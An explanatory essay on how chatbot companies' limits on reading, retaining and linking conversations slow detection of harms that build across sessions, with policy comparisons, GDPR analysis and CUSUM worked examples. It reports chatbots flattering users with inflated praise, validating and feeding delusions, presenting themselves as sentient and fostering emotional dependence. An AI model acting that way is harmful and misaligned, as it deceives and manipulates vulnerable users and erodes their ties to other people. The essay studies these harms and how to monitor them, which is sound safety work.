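# Privacy limits on reviewing chatbot conversations and the delayed discovery of cumulative harms

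## What chatbot companies record, and which harms build up over many sessions

A consumer chatbot is a program that answers messages from the public through an app or a website. It runs on a large language model, a system that has learned from large amounts of text how to continue a conversation. ChatGPT from OpenAI, Claude from Anthropic and Gemini from Google are general assistants, while companion apps such as Replika offer a chatbot as a friend or partner. People bring personal troubles to both kinds. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) cites surveys in which 16% of US adults had used AI for companionship and 24% had used chatbots for mental health.

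Chatbot companies store conversations and promise to limit who reads them, how long they are kept and how freely one chat is connected with another. These promises protect users, but they may also hinder safety work, because some harms take weeks to develop. Over dozens of chats, a user may come to believe something false and frightening, or may gradually stop confiding in anyone except the chatbot. A session is one continuous conversation between a user and a chatbot, so opening a new chat starts a new session. Cumulative harm develops over many sessions and may not be visible in any one of them. Detection lag is the time between the start of a harm and its recognition by someone able to act on it.

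### The path of one message

Suppose a woman tells ChatGPT that her sister has stopped answering her calls. The model generates a reply from her message, the earlier messages in the session, and perhaps some saved notes about her.

Chatbot companies run automated checks on the exchange. Many of these are classifiers, which score a message or conversation for a defined feature, such as signs of self-harm. In *Helping people when they need it most* (2025), OpenAI said it automatically blocks replies that its classifiers find go against the model's safety training. It also admitted that some replies had slipped through, usually because a classifier had underrated their severity. OpenAI's page on transparency and content moderation, *Trasparenza e moderazione dei contenuti*, lists other tools, including blocklists and hash-matching, which compares files with the digital fingerprints of known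 illegal material. None of these checks flags a message about a sister's silence.

The exchange then goes into a log. If the woman later clears the chat, OpenAI deletes it within 30 days, according to its help page on consumer data, unless it has already separated the chat from her account and identity or has to keep it for security or legal reasons. The retention period is how long a company keeps a chat, or data derived from it, before deleting it. Derived data, such as a risk score or a two-line summary, can have a quite different retention period from the chat itself.

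A company's staff or contractors may read users' chats while the logs are kept, but companies limit this human review. OpenAI lists four grounds for it on a help page: investigating abuse or a security incident, giving support or fixing faults, handling legal matters, and improving its models (users can opt out of the last). A user who is doing badly and has not asked for help does not obviously fit any of these, though OpenAI does have people look at some such chats. By default, Anthropic bars its employees from reading consumer conversations unless the user agrees to share them with feedback or the company needs a review to enforce its usage policy.

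Linking means connecting a user's separate sessions in order to analyze them together. Because people log in, companies usually have the data to do this, but their safety systems may not use it. A chatbot's memory feature can be confused with a safety record. Memory carries facts about the user from one session into the next so that replies feel more personal, and the user can adjust it. A safety record helps a person or a system recognize danger. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) introduced one such record, the "safety summary", which is a short factual note about earlier warning signs. A specially trained model writes these notes, and OpenAI keeps them for a limited time and uses them only where a serious safety concern arises. OpenAI says they are separate from personalization and long-term memory.

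A chatbot can therefore remember a great deal while its maker keeps no safety record. ChatGPT might greet a man who believes he is a prophet as one in every new chat, even though no system at the company has ever compared two of his sessions. Users can also supply the memory themselves. One person whose logs Moore and colleagues studied obtained a ritual text from the chatbot that preserved its "personality", then pasted it into one new conversation after another, so the delusion continued across sessions whether or not the company's monitoring did.

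### Two harms that grow between sessions

The logs in that study are the best available record of a delusion building up over time. Moore and colleagues collected them from 19 people who reported psychological harm from chatbots, many of them members of a support group. The logs held 391,562 messages in 4,761 sessions, or roughly 250 sessions and 20,000 messages per person. Half of the sessions had 14 messages or fewer, but some were so long that the average was about 82. The common picture of one endless conversation and the picture of many short ones are therefore both partly right.

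A reader of one short conversation might have found nothing unusual. Around half of the logs contained homemade scientific theories, such as ones about faster-than-light travel. Early in such a case, a user asks about physics and the chatbot calls his question deep, as it routinely does for students and hobbyists. By the researchers' automated coding, 37.5% of the chatbot's messages across all the logs ascribed grand significance to the user or the ideas under discussion. One inflated compliment is merely annoying, but thousands of them are more serious for a person who is sleeping less and has begun to draft letters to the authorities. Another participant began with an ordinary use, writing fiction with the chatbot, and ended up believing that it was a sentient version of one of the characters.

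The later sessions were often alarming even when read alone. The same coding found delusional thinking in 15.5% of the users' messages. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), a study of 1.5 million Claude conversations by researchers at Anthropic, the ACS Research Group and the University of Toronto, found that when a chatbot fed distorted beliefs, the distortion usually escalated within a single conversation. Linking sessions would therefore mostly help reviewers notice a pattern earlier, while each session still looks harmless.

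It is unknown how long these harms take to build up. Moore and colleagues chose people who already knew they had been harmed, had no diagnoses to go on, and warn that their codes also fit conversations without delusions. No one can tell from these 19 logs how many other users had similar flattering chats about physics and came to no harm. *DelusionEval* (2026) replayed real conversation histories from 18 users to chatbots newer than those in the logs, and they still showed the behaviors typical of delusional spirals.

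Dependence on a companion is harder to notice. A participant in the interview study *Breaking Up is Hard to Do* (2026) said that when she greeted her AI companion in the morning and told him she loved him, he would ask her again and again whether she really did. Other participants also came to feel responsible for a companion's emotional needs. In *From Reliance to Overreliance* (2026), a study of relational risks in AI companionship, dependence often took the form of users increasingly turning to the companion for support and reassurance.

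Harm that builds up gradually can be hard to see in any single conversation. A person who asks a companion app for comfort after a quarrel is using it as advertised. The log of her fortieth evening may match the log of her first almost word for word, even though she now uses the app more often and no longer calls the people she used to turn to. This can also happen with general-purpose chatbots. *Stumbling Into AI Emotional Dependence* (2026) points to an experiment in which 981 people talked to ordinary ChatGPT for five minutes a day over 28 days. The preferences of those who discussed personal or open-ended topics shifted substantially. The paper attributes the shift to path dependence, meaning that someone who has confided in a chatbot once and received a warm answer is more likely to do so again.

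Linking a user's sessions would help to some extent. *Measuring Risk, Not Harm* (Akpinar, Kim and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Microsoft, notes that a single affectionate or flattering reply may be benign where repeated or escalating ones are not. It adds that the harm itself does not appear in telemetry, the usage data that a running product sends back to its maker. Even a complete, linked history of the woman's chats would not contain the phone call she decided not to make, unless she mentioned it. Companies that have begun to carry warnings across sessions have also started with other harms. As of May 2026, OpenAI's safety summaries covered suicide, self-harm and harm to others, but not growing dependence or most of the course of a delusion.

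### Noticing, discovering and estimating

"Detecting harm" can mean several jobs, and they need different data.

OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) describes a system for noticing when a particular user is in trouble. An adult user names a friend or relative in advance. If automated monitoring picks up talk of self-harm that suggests a serious danger, ChatGPT tells the user that it may alert that person, and a small team of trained reviewers looks at the situation, aiming to finish in under an hour. If they agree that the danger is serious, the contact receives a safety signal, a brief notice that self-harm came up in a worrying way, without chat details or a transcript. The system depends on knowing whose account it is and on a person being allowed to look, but hardly on old logs.

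A classifier cannot score a feature that nobody has defined, so the discovery of a new type of harm tends to start with a person who sees a few strange cases and wonders about them. *What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation, reports that in March 2025 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and other leaders received a wave of puzzling emails from people who felt that ChatGPT understood them as nobody ever had and was revealing the mysteries of the universe to them. The company's chief strategy officer said that these messages brought the new behavior to its attention. Discovery depends more on having detailed cases than on having many of them. Moore and colleagues, for example, built a detailed inventory of warning signs from 19 volunteered chat histories.

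Companies can estimate how common a known harm is through aggregate analysis, the study of many conversations using grouped summaries or counts that should not identify anyone. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimated that about 0.07% of weekly users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, and 0.15% showed signs of heightened emotional attachment. With 800 million weekly users, that meant about 560,000 and 1.2 million people. OpenAI cautioned that because these events are so rare, small changes in method can change the estimates substantially.

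Sharma and colleagues rated 0.076% of conversations in a week of Claude traffic from December 2025 as having a severe potential to distort the user's picture of reality. This figure isn't directly comparable to OpenAI's 0.07%, which is the share of users who showed symptoms in a week. Sharma and colleagues counted conversations, so a single user with ten bad sessions could count ten times, and they looked largely at what the chatbot was encouraging. Neither figure measures how many people got worse over several weeks.

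A privacy limit can prevent one of these jobs and barely affect another. A ban on human reading, for example, would have little effect on the estimate by Sharma and colleagues, who had language models rate the conversations and write the group summaries, and who state that no user data was viewed without permission. The same ban would shut down Trusted Contact, which sends an alert only after a trained person has checked.

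Disconnecting chats from user accounts makes it harder for reviewers to detect harms that build up over many sessions. According to Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice*, reviewers read a subset of Gemini chats to judge whether the replies were inaccurate or harmful. Google disconnects the chats from users' accounts before sending them to outside service providers, and keeps reviewed chats for up to three years. A contractor can read a disturbing reply, and perhaps recognize a new kind of failure in it, but cannot look up the same person's earlier chats or warn that person.

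Short retention periods mainly make it harder to study past trends. They would not affect a classifier that scores each message as it arrives. Sharma and colleagues wanted to know whether the patterns had become more common over a year, but ordinary Claude logs did not go back far enough. They instead used chats that users had rated with a thumbs up or down, which Anthropic keeps for longer. The rates rose in these chats, especially after May 2025. However, people who rate chats are not typical users, and the researchers could not tell whether Claude, its users or the way people give feedback had changed.

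The ban on linking transcripts had its deepest effect in that study, where it shaped what the team set out to look for before they measured anything. Privacy restrictions confined them to single transcripts, so they defined their subject as something that can happen within a single situation. They chose warning signs such as attachment and reliance partly because one transcript could reveal them.

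### Hidden, or not looked for

Sharma and colleagues, a team that included Anthropic staff, wanted to study how chatbots affect people but could not follow anyone from one chat to the next. This is the best reason to think that limits on reading, keeping and linking chats could have hidden cumulative harms from the companies.

The rival explanation is that the companies could have seen these harms and did not look. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that while the disturbing conversations of 2025 were going on, OpenAI's investigations team was looking for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation material, but the company was not yet searching chats for signs of self-harm or psychological distress. Its search for fraud shows that it had logs and could search them. Some of the evidence did not require a search. The 28-day experiment with 981 people, which was partly OpenAI's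 own, found that the heaviest users had, on average, the worst mental and social outcomes. Hill and Valentino-DeVries write that these findings appeared online in the same month as the emails. The researchers' idea of nudging people to take breaks during marathon sessions was then not pursued for months, for reasons unrelated to privacy, including some colleagues' view that the study was too small and not rigorous enough.

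It is slightly unfair to say that companies did not look for some of these harms. Investigators know what fraud looks like, but in early 2025 hardly anyone had a working description of a delusion that a chatbot feeds. Every safety team, however, had heard of self-harm. The delay may also have an engineering explanation. In August 2025 OpenAI was still researching how ChatGPT should respond when someone expresses suicidal intent in one chat and then opens another, and its safety summaries followed only in May 2026. Yet by the spring of 2025 its engineers had already been improving the chatbot's memory to make a better product. That order of events looks more like a choice of priorities than the effect of a privacy rule, although a rule may have slowed the safety work in ways that outsiders cannot see. Settling the question for any one harm requires knowing when the company held the relevant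 chats in a form it was free to connect, and when somebody first searched them for that harm.

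## Why a gradual harm is hard to see when sessions are not linked

Linking sessions matters most when no single one would worry a reviewer. *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* (Li, Jiang and Liu, 2026) describes a hypothetical user who keeps asking an assistant whether a disagreement proves that other people cannot be trusted. Each reply acknowledges his distress, offers a plausible reading of events and breaks no rule. But across the sessions, the assistant keeps validating the same account, and he finds it increasingly hard to consider alternatives.

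The following example shows what a company misses by reviewing this man's sessions one at a time. Its numbers are illustrative, and nobody has measured them. Suppose a classifier gives every session a risk score. The scores of ordinary sessions follow a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, so about two thirds of them fall between −1 and 1. A harmful course of conversations raises the mean to 0.3. The man has six sessions a week for ten weeks, or 60 sessions, well below the roughly 250 per person in the logs that Moore and colleagues collected.

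### One session against sixty

If the company accepts false alarms on 1% of ordinary sessions, its alarm line is 2.33. About 2% of the man's sessions cross that line, which is only about twice the rate for ordinary sessions.

Now suppose the company links the man's n sessions, adds up the scores and divides the total by √n. For an ordinary user, this combined score still has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, so the same line gives 1% false alarms. For the man, each session adds 0.3 to the total on average, while the random part of the total grows only with √n. His combined score therefore shifts by 0.3 × √n on average.

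| Sessions combined | Time at six a week | Shift in the combined score | Chance of catching the harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | – | 0.30 | 2% |
| 6 | 1 week | 0.73 | 6% |
| 26 | 30 days | 1.53 | 21% |
| 60 | 10 weeks | 2.32 | 50% |
| 145 | 24 weeks | 3.61 | 90% |

Because of the square root, halving the harm's effect on the score would quadruple the number of sessions needed. If the harm moved the score by 0.15 instead of 0.3, the company would need 240 sessions to reach 50%.

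Comparing the first row with the fourth somewhat understates how well the unlinked classifier does, because it has 60 chances to catch the man. There is a 73% chance that at least one of his sessions crosses the line, but the chance is 45% even for an ordinary user with 60 sessions. To hold false alarms to 1% of users over the ten weeks, the company would have to raise the line for single sessions to about 3.6, which would catch about 3% of the people on a harmful course. Adding up each user's session scores catches 50% of them at the same false-alarm rate.

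Even the linked test produces mostly false alarms when the harm is rare. Among a million such users, of whom 1,000 are on a harmful course, the test finds 500 of them and also flags about 10,000 people who are fine. OpenAI makes a similar point about its own detection of distress, noting that if a disease affects one person in 10,000, even a highly accurate test may flag more healthy people than sick ones. An alarm from linked scores is therefore a reason to look more closely at someone, but a poor basis for drastic action.

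### What a 30-day window removes

If the company deletes the scores along with the chats after 30 days, the test can use at most the latest 26 or so sessions. Its chance of catching the man at the end of the ten weeks falls from 50% to 21%. Even if he goes on for a year, each month's scores will provide about as little evidence as the last month's.

This result depends on the harm staying constant. *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior in mental health* (2026) scored 810 conversations between chatbots and simulated users and found four typical paths. Conversations stayed at low risk, escalated gradually, turned bad just after the first turn and stayed bad, or got worse and then recovered. These paths describe single conversations, but there is no obvious reason to expect harm over many weeks to be steadier.

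Suppose the man's mean score climbs by 0.01 with every session, from almost nothing to 0.6. After ten weeks, a test on the full history catches him 51% of the time, and a test on only the last 26 sessions catches him 54% of the time. Dropping the early sessions doesn't weaken the test because they held almost no evidence. In the fifth week, a test on everything so far would have caught him only 7% of the time. A short retention period does the most damage to the detection of a mild, steady harm. When a harm escalates, the company eventually has enough data but has trouble detecting the harm early.

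### Keeping a running score

A company does not have to keep ten weeks of chats to use ten weeks of evidence. Factories have long faced a similar problem, with machines that drift slightly out of adjustment, and in 1954 the statistician E. S. Page proposed a simple remedy, the cumulative-sum test or CUSUM. For scores like the ones above, the textbook chapter *Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II* gives it as

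C(t) = max(0, C(t−1) + x(t) − k).

Here x(t) is the score of the latest session, C(t−1) is the running total before it, and k is a small allowance subtracted each time. The alarm goes off when C rises above a chosen limit, h. The best value of k is half the shift the company wants to detect, so 0.15 in this example. If the man's first four sessions score 0.4, −0.9, 1.1 and 0.7, the running total goes 0.25, 0, 0.95, 1.50. The second session would have taken the total below zero, but the formula stops it there. Without that floor, a cheerful spring could push a user's total well below zero, and a bad summer would have to cancel that out before the alarm could go off.

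For an ordinary user, the total falls by 0.15 per session on average and keeps returning to zero. For someone on a harmful course, it rises by 0.15 per session on average. With the alarm threshold h set at 12, a standard approximation gives one false alarm per user in about 1,000 sessions, or roughly three years at six sessions a week. It gives an average delay of about 66 sessions, or eleven weeks, before a true alarm.

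That is slow, but *Window-Limited CUSUM for Sequential Change Detection* (Xie, Moustakides and Xie, 2022) restates the classic result that, for a known shift and a fixed rate of false alarms, no test has a shorter worst-case average delay than CUSUM. The delay grows with the logarithm of the time between false alarms, divided by the information that each session carries, which here is half the square of the shift, or 0.045. Each doubling of the time between false alarms therefore adds about 15 sessions to the delay. A company can make false alarms much rarer with a fairly small increase in delay, but a weaker signal takes much longer to detect whatever the company does.

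Xie and colleagues note that each update requires only the new score and the previous value of the total. The company therefore needs to store one number per account and no text. It could score each session the same day and delete the chat on schedule without losing anything this test uses. However, it would have to be free to keep the number for longer than the chat, and the number is itself sensitive because it is a guess about the account holder's mental state.

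The calculation above assumes that the company knows how large a shift to look for. When the size is unknown, the usual approach is to test every possible starting point within a recent window, and Xie and colleagues point out that this window must be at least as long as the detection delay. In the example, that requires stored scores from about 66 sessions, but a 30-day period contains only 26. Their method estimates the size of the shift from a much shorter window and uses the running total to account for earlier sessions.

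English hospitals are already monitored for patterns across patient records. *Investigating the association of alerts from a national mortality surveillance system* describes a system at Imperial College London that has applied CUSUM charts to routine administrative records since 2007 and sends hospital trusts monthly alerts about unusual death rates. An early alert was critical in triggering the investigation of Stafford Hospital, which uncovered severe failings in emergency care. Finding the pattern did not require anyone to read every patient's notes, but people did have to follow up the alert.

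That follow-up is the weak point of a text-free score. Steiner, Cook and colleagues (2000) applied the method to heart surgery in *Monitoring surgical performance using risk-adjusted cumulative sum charts*. They insist that an independent clinician must examine the deaths behind a signal, because the chart can show an excess of deaths but not its cause. If a chatbot company had deleted the man's older chats, it could examine only his latest few weeks after an alarm.

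The company also cannot recalculate a running score after deleting the chats. If it learns in June how to recognize a delusion fed by a chatbot, it cannot rescore the deleted sessions from April. A running score misses conversations that are worrying only in combination. OpenAI describes cases where one conversation contains subtle signs of harmful intent and a later one contains requests that look benign without that context. A classifier that reads only the later conversation gives it an ordinary score, so adding up the scores does not reveal the risk. Detecting these cases requires some record of content, such as the safety summaries that OpenAI introduced.

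### What a pool of unlinked sessions can show

If the company removes the account names and pools all the scores, 60 mildly worrying sessions from one man produce the same scores as one such session from each of 60 people, who may just be having a bad day. No analysis of the pooled scores can tell the two cases apart.

The company can still track the average score. If one session in 1,000 belongs to someone on a harmful course, the average rises by 0.3 ÷ 1,000, or 0.0003. The random error in an average of N scores is 1 ÷ √N, so detecting that rise at three standard errors, a fairly strict standard of proof, takes about 100 million sessions. Counting the sessions above the alarm line is no better, since their share rises only from 1% to about 1.001%.

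A service with hundreds of millions of weekly users can collect a hundred million sessions, but the average moves for other reasons too. If students come back in September and shift it by 0.01, that change is more than thirty times as large as the signal, and collecting more sessions does not remove it. A new version of the model or a retrained classifier can have the same effect. OpenAI says that its own estimates of distress may move as its users' behavior changes, and those estimates concern fairly conspicuous signs. A mild shift in one session out of 1,000 would be far harder to track.

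Li and colleagues observe that an average can hide a harmed subgroup, and that splitting users into subgroups can produce unreliable findings unless the analysis is well designed. If sessions are not linked, the company cannot pick out the users whose scores have been rising, who are the most important subgroup.

Linking even a few sessions per person helps a lot if the company only wants to know how many people are affected. Suppose 2% of sessions raise a flag. With one session per person, the company cannot tell whether everyone has a 2% chance of a flag in each session or one person in fifty raises a flag every time. With two linked sessions per person, it can, because 0.04% of people would raise two flags in the first case and 2% in the second. *Learning Populations of Parameters* (2017) studies the general problem, using the example of records showing whether each of a million people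 had the flu in each of the past five years. Five years of records are too few to estimate accurately how prone one person is to flu, but together the records give a good estimate of how proneness varies across the population.

The number of observations per person still matters. *Maximum Likelihood Estimation for Learning Populations of Parameters* (Vinayak, Kong and colleagues, 2019) shows that the error from taking each person's observed rate at face value shrinks only as the records per person grow, however many people there are. Better methods gain something from a larger population, but they also improve with longer records. A company could therefore use short chains of sessions under a temporary code to learn that a problem exists and roughly how big it is, but to find the man himself, it needs the long chain attached to an account.

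### Correlated scores and people who always score high

The 50% figure rests on two assumptions that would not hold for real users. The first is that each session gives independent evidence. Moods last for days, and a chatbot with memory may pick up yesterday's theme, so neighboring scores are probably correlated. Akpinar and colleagues found a similar pattern within conversations, where risky replies cluster. Suppose that each score has a correlation of 0.3 with the one before it, and that the correlation fades as sessions get further apart. The 60 sessions then give only as much evidence as about 33 independent ones. If the company kept the same alarm line, false alarms would rise from 1% of users to about 4%. If it moved the line to restore the 1% rate, it would catch 27% of harmful courses instead of 50%.

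The second assumption, that every ordinary user has a mean score of 0, is the more serious problem. A crime novelist who drafts murder scenes with a chatbot might average 0.5 in perfect health. A single session of hers crosses the 1% line about 3% of the time, but her 60 linked sessions together cross it 94% of the time. Linking accumulates evidence of anything constant about a person, including the kind of work she does.

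Better classifiers may reduce this problem, but they have trouble with fiction as well. Moore and colleagues revised their automated coding many times to separate role-play from sincere statements, and still report misclassifications. When Akpinar and colleagues used a language model to find chatbots claiming to have a body in excerpts from the companion app Replika, 77% of the replies it flagged contained stage directions between asterisks, the usual way of writing actions in role-play.

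Heart surgeons have the same complaint about unadjusted charts, since the best surgeons often get the sickest patients. Steiner and colleagues solved this by scoring each death according to the patient's risk before surgery. In their data, a low-risk patient's death added 0.67 to the running total, while a much higher-risk patient's death added only 0.26. For chatbot users, the natural adjustment is to compare each person with their own past. The novelist's 0.5 then counts as normal for her, and an alarm means that she has changed.

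There is evidence that personal baselines can work. Smit and Snippe (2023), in *Real-time monitoring of increases in restlessness to assess idiographic risk of recurrence*, followed 41 people with a history of depression who were coming off antidepressants. Participants rated their restlessness on a phone five times a day for four months. The researchers averaged each day's ratings to reduce the correlation between neighboring scores, used the first 28 days as each person's baseline, and tracked a running average that gave recent days more weight, a method closely related to CUSUM. This method signaled a rise in 15 of the 22 people whose symptoms returned and in 5 of the 19 who stayed well. In 10 of the 15, the signal came at least a month before the relapse.

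A month's warning would be very valuable to the man in the example. But these volunteers answered a direct question about how they felt, which is a less noisy measurement than a classifier's guess from a chat about a quarrel. More than half of the volunteers also relapsed. If only one user in 1,000 were in trouble, the chart would produce nearly 400 false alarms for every true one at the same accuracy.

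Estimating the man's normal level also requires past sessions. At six sessions a week, a 28-day baseline contains 24 sessions, and the average of 24 scores has a random error of about 0.2, two thirds of the shift the company is looking for. Comparing his next 60 sessions with this baseline detects the shift 14% of the time, down from 50% when the company knew his normal level in advance. A 300-session baseline would raise the detection rate to 42%, but would take almost a year to collect. If the company keeps only 30 days of scores, the baseline and the comparison have to fit into 26 sessions, and the detection rate is 6%.

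In *Detecting warning signs for psychopathology in real time while accounting for context*, Schreuder, Schat and Ceulemans (2026) also advise collecting a large amount of baseline data, and they used 300 observations in their simulations. When the chart allowed for weekends and upsetting events, which change anyone's mood, true warnings appeared up to 16 observations earlier, with no increase in false alarms. To make similar allowances, a chatbot company would have to learn from users' conversations that the man has exams this week or that the novelist has started a new book.

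Like the running total, the baseline can be stored as a few numbers, so the company could delete the text and the individual scores after using them. Storing more data would not help with a user who was already unwell when he opened his account, because his baseline would record the harm as his normal state.

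## Limits on reading, keeping and linking chats, and the reasons for them

A running score or a personal baseline is useful only if the company may keep it for months and link it to an account. The law sets some of the rules on this, but most are promises that companies make in privacy policies and help pages. For ordinary consumers in the second half of 2026, the relevant documents are OpenAI's *Chat and file retention in ChatGPT* and, for flagged content, its *Europe privacy policy*; Anthropic's *How long do you store my data?*; Google's Gemini notice; and Replika's *Privacy Policy*.

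| | OpenAI (ChatGPT) | Anthropic (Claude) | Google (Gemini) | Replika |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary chats | Until the user deletes them | As long as "reasonably necessary"; no fixed limit | 18 months by default; the user can choose 3 months, 36 months or no limit | Text 24 months; photos, video and voice 12 months |
| Temporary or incognito chats | No training or new memories; a copy for up to 30 days for safety | No training; no separate period given | No training; 72 hours | No such mode in the policy |
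| Deletion by the user | Within 30 days, unless already separated from the account or needed for security or legal reasons | Within 30 days, with exceptions for legal and policy reasons | At any time, but chats that reviewers have read stay for up to 3 years | Profile, memories and diary within 60 days of closing the account |
| Flagged chats | May stay longer after a ban; no fixed period | Text up to 2 years, classifier scores up to 7 | May stay longer for security and abuse prevention; no fixed period | Safety data for as long as the account exists |
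| Who may read | Authorized staff and contractors, on four grounds | Staff, to enforce the usage policy or with the user's permission | Trained reviewers, including contractors, for a subset of chats | Human reviewers "where necessary", after signs of serious harm |

These retention periods are no great obstacle for users who keep the default settings. At six sessions a week, Replika's 24-month period covers more than 600 sessions, and the test on linked scores needed 60 sessions to detect half of the harmful courses.

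However, the text that companies keep longest is often no longer linked to an account. If the user allows training, Anthropic may hold de-identified chats for up to five years. OpenAI promises European users that it will not try to re-identify de-identified data unless the law requires it. An analyst who finds a frightening chat in such an archive may learn that a new kind of harm exists, but under a promise like OpenAI's, the company cannot try to find out who wrote it.

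Temporary chats are even harder to follow. OpenAI says a user can let a temporary ChatGPT conversation draw on existing memories, so the chatbot may reply using months of confidences while the new conversation adds nothing to them. According to OpenAI's *Temporary chat in ChatGPT*, the company may keep a copy for up to 30 days for safety purposes. Google's 72-hour retention period would cover two or three of the man's sessions in the earlier example, and a test that links them would flag him about 3% of the time.

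McNeal (2026), in *Google now lets Gemini users opt out of AI training*, reports that users will be able to keep their chat history without contributing to training, and that Google will store chats for around two months when history is off. The current period with history off is also 72 hours, so Google will keep these chats about twenty times longer, which gives people who switch history off no added privacy. Two months of scores would raise the chance of catching the man to about 43%, if Google scored and linked the chats for that purpose.

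A company can learn something about how people use its app without the text of their chats. Replika records events such as feature usage for each account and keeps these analytics, which exclude conversation content, for up to 24 months. Someone who opened the app twice a week in March and five times a night in June would stand out in these records. Replika also lists usage data among the information its safety systems may use. But it describes those systems as detecting content that indicates a risk of serious harm, and someone who spends more and more evenings with the app may never write anything like that.

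### What a score can show without its text

When Anthropic's automated systems flag a chat as violating its usage policy, Anthropic may keep the text for up to two years and the classifier's scores for up to seven. It may therefore still have the scores as long as five years after deleting the text.

Such scores, if stored with dates and accounts, still show how often the systems flagged someone and whether the flags came close together. Across many accounts, old scores can show whether a kind of violation is becoming more common, as long as the company also records which version of the classifier produced each one, because a score of 0.8 may mean different things in different versions. But nobody can tell from a score whether the user was writing a novel, or whether the chatbot calmed the conversation down or made it worse.

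The seven-year rule does little to help detect cumulative harm because it covers only flagged chats, and a man whose beliefs are slowly hardening breaks no usage policy. Even if the classifier flagged every session that scored above a threshold exceeded by 1% of ordinary sessions, he would average 1.3 flags over his ten weeks, against 0.6 for an ordinary user. Over seven years, the ordinary user would collect about 22 flags by chance. Most of the evidence is in the slightly raised scores of the man's other sessions, which the rule does not cover.

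Keeping only a score, without the conversation behind it, also makes it harder for users to defend themselves. A crime novelist whose murder scenes set off the classifier could clear herself by pointing to the text, but after two years the text may no longer exist.

### What European law allows

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies to reading, keeping and linking chats, and the United Kingdom has kept a close copy of it. Its principle of purpose limitation requires a company to state its purposes when it collects personal data, and bars it from reusing the data for incompatible ones. This does little to obstruct safety monitoring, because a company can name safety as a purpose at the outset, as OpenAI, Google and Replika do. The principle matters more when someone wants to reuse data collected for another purpose, for example to judge a user's state of mind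 from a chat she attached to a bug report.

With users' consent, OpenAI uses past chats to make advertisements more relevant on its Free and Go plans in Europe. It could also ask users for permission to connect their chats for safety.

Storage limitation, the second principle, means that a company may keep data in identifiable form only for as long as the purpose requires. The GDPR sets no number of days, so the 30-day and 72-hour periods are the companies' own choices. A company would have a case for keeping scores for ten weeks if it could show that gradual harms take that long to detect, but the evidence on how quickly these harms develop is poor. Companies may keep data longer if they use it only for research or statistics and apply safeguards.

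The harder legal problem is health data. The GDPR prohibits processing data about a person's physical or mental health unless one of a few exceptions applies. A score that estimates whether someone is losing touch with reality is very probably health data, even if he has never mentioned a diagnosis. In 2022 the EU's Court of Justice held that the similar protection for other sensitive facts also covers facts that someone could only deduce from ordinary data.

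Companies usually justify safety monitoring by their "legitimate interests", a flexible ground that requires them to weigh their reasons against the user's rights. If a user objects, the company must stop unless it has compelling grounds to continue. Legitimate interests can be enough for ordinary personal data but are not among the exceptions for health data, so monitoring for delusions or self-harm must also meet one of those exceptions.

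One exception protects a person's vital interests, and OpenAI gives this as the ground for its teen safety alerts. For health data, the exception applies only when the person is physically or legally unable to consent, which describes an unconscious person better than someone typing to a chatbot. Even read generously, it covers only emergencies. A warning would help the man in the example most in his twentieth session, when his life is not in danger.

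A second exception covers substantial public interest, but only where EU or national law provides for it. A parliament could pass a statute allowing chatbot companies to look for specified harms under set conditions. The research exception also needs a basis in law, and it would be better suited to estimating how common a harm is than to contacting a particular user.

That leaves explicit consent. Replika asks users not to share health information and treats anyone who still does so after seeing the notice as having explicitly consented. This is a strange request from an app that offers emotional closeness. The consent also looks weak, because the GDPR calls for a specific and unambiguous statement and these users have only kept typing. Even if it were valid, it would not cover monitoring, because Replika limits it to generating replies and running the app's core functions.

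A sounder approach would be to ask users plainly at sign-up whether the company may compare their chats over time to look for signs that they are becoming unwell. Many would probably agree. But they could withdraw consent at any time, and people who had come to believe they were under surveillance would be among the first to do so.

### A court order that overrode deletion

A court can override a company's promise to delete chats. In 2025 the New York Times, which is suing OpenAI over the use of its articles, and other plaintiffs obtained an order that made the company preserve users' content in case it held evidence for their claims. OpenAI called the demand sweeping and unnecessary, and appealed. According to OpenAI's *How we're responding to The New York Times' data demands* (2025), the order covered Free, Plus, Pro and Team users of ChatGPT and most developers who build on OpenAI's models.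 OpenAI had to keep chats that users had deleted, which it would normally have erased within 30 days. The order did not cover the Enterprise and Edu versions, or business customers with zero data retention, whose prompts OpenAI never stores.

OpenAI's duty to keep new data ended on 26 September 2025. In October, it still held user data from April to September, although it was no longer required to keep conversations from the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the United Kingdom. It said it would not hand the data to the newspaper, the court or anyone else "at this time".

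The puzzling emails about ChatGPT's revelations had reached OpenAI's leaders in March 2025, so the archive that the copyright dispute preserved from those months probably contains many conversations in which delusions were forming, including some that users later deleted. It may be one of the best records of the problem anywhere. But only a small legal and security team may open it, and OpenAI may use it only to meet its legal obligations, so it isn't available to anyone who studies delusions.

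### Contractors who grade ChatGPT's answers

Companies also let people read chats to improve the product. *Inside ‘Project Lily’* (Cox, 2026), a September 2026 article on the technology site 404 Media, reported that OpenAI was hiring hundreds of contractors to read real users' prompts, sometimes with the whole conversation, and to rate and criticize the replies. According to internal documents, the contractors were training ChatGPT to be less flattering and to stop presenting itself as human. They do not see usernames. OpenAI tries to remove personal information first but acknowledged that sensitive details can get through.

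Constantin (2026), in *Hundreds of contractors are reportedly reading real ChatGPT conversations*, reports that reviewers can see a summary of the user's memories above the prompt. The summary sometimes shows what the person has used ChatGPT for before and where in the world they may live.

This kind of reading could reveal the chatbot's part in a cumulative harm. A grader can spot inflated praise in a single reply, and marking it down may protect people whose chats nobody reads. Whole conversations also give graders the kind of detail people need to recognize a new type of harm, if someone asks them to report what they find odd as well as grade it.

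Reviewers are much less likely to see what happens to a user over time. Suppose they read one session in 10,000. For a service with more than 900 million users, that is at least 90,000 sessions, even if each user has only one. The reviewers would have a 0.6% chance of seeing any of the man's 60 sessions and about a one in 56,000 chance of seeing two. Without usernames, they would have no reliable way of knowing that both came from him.

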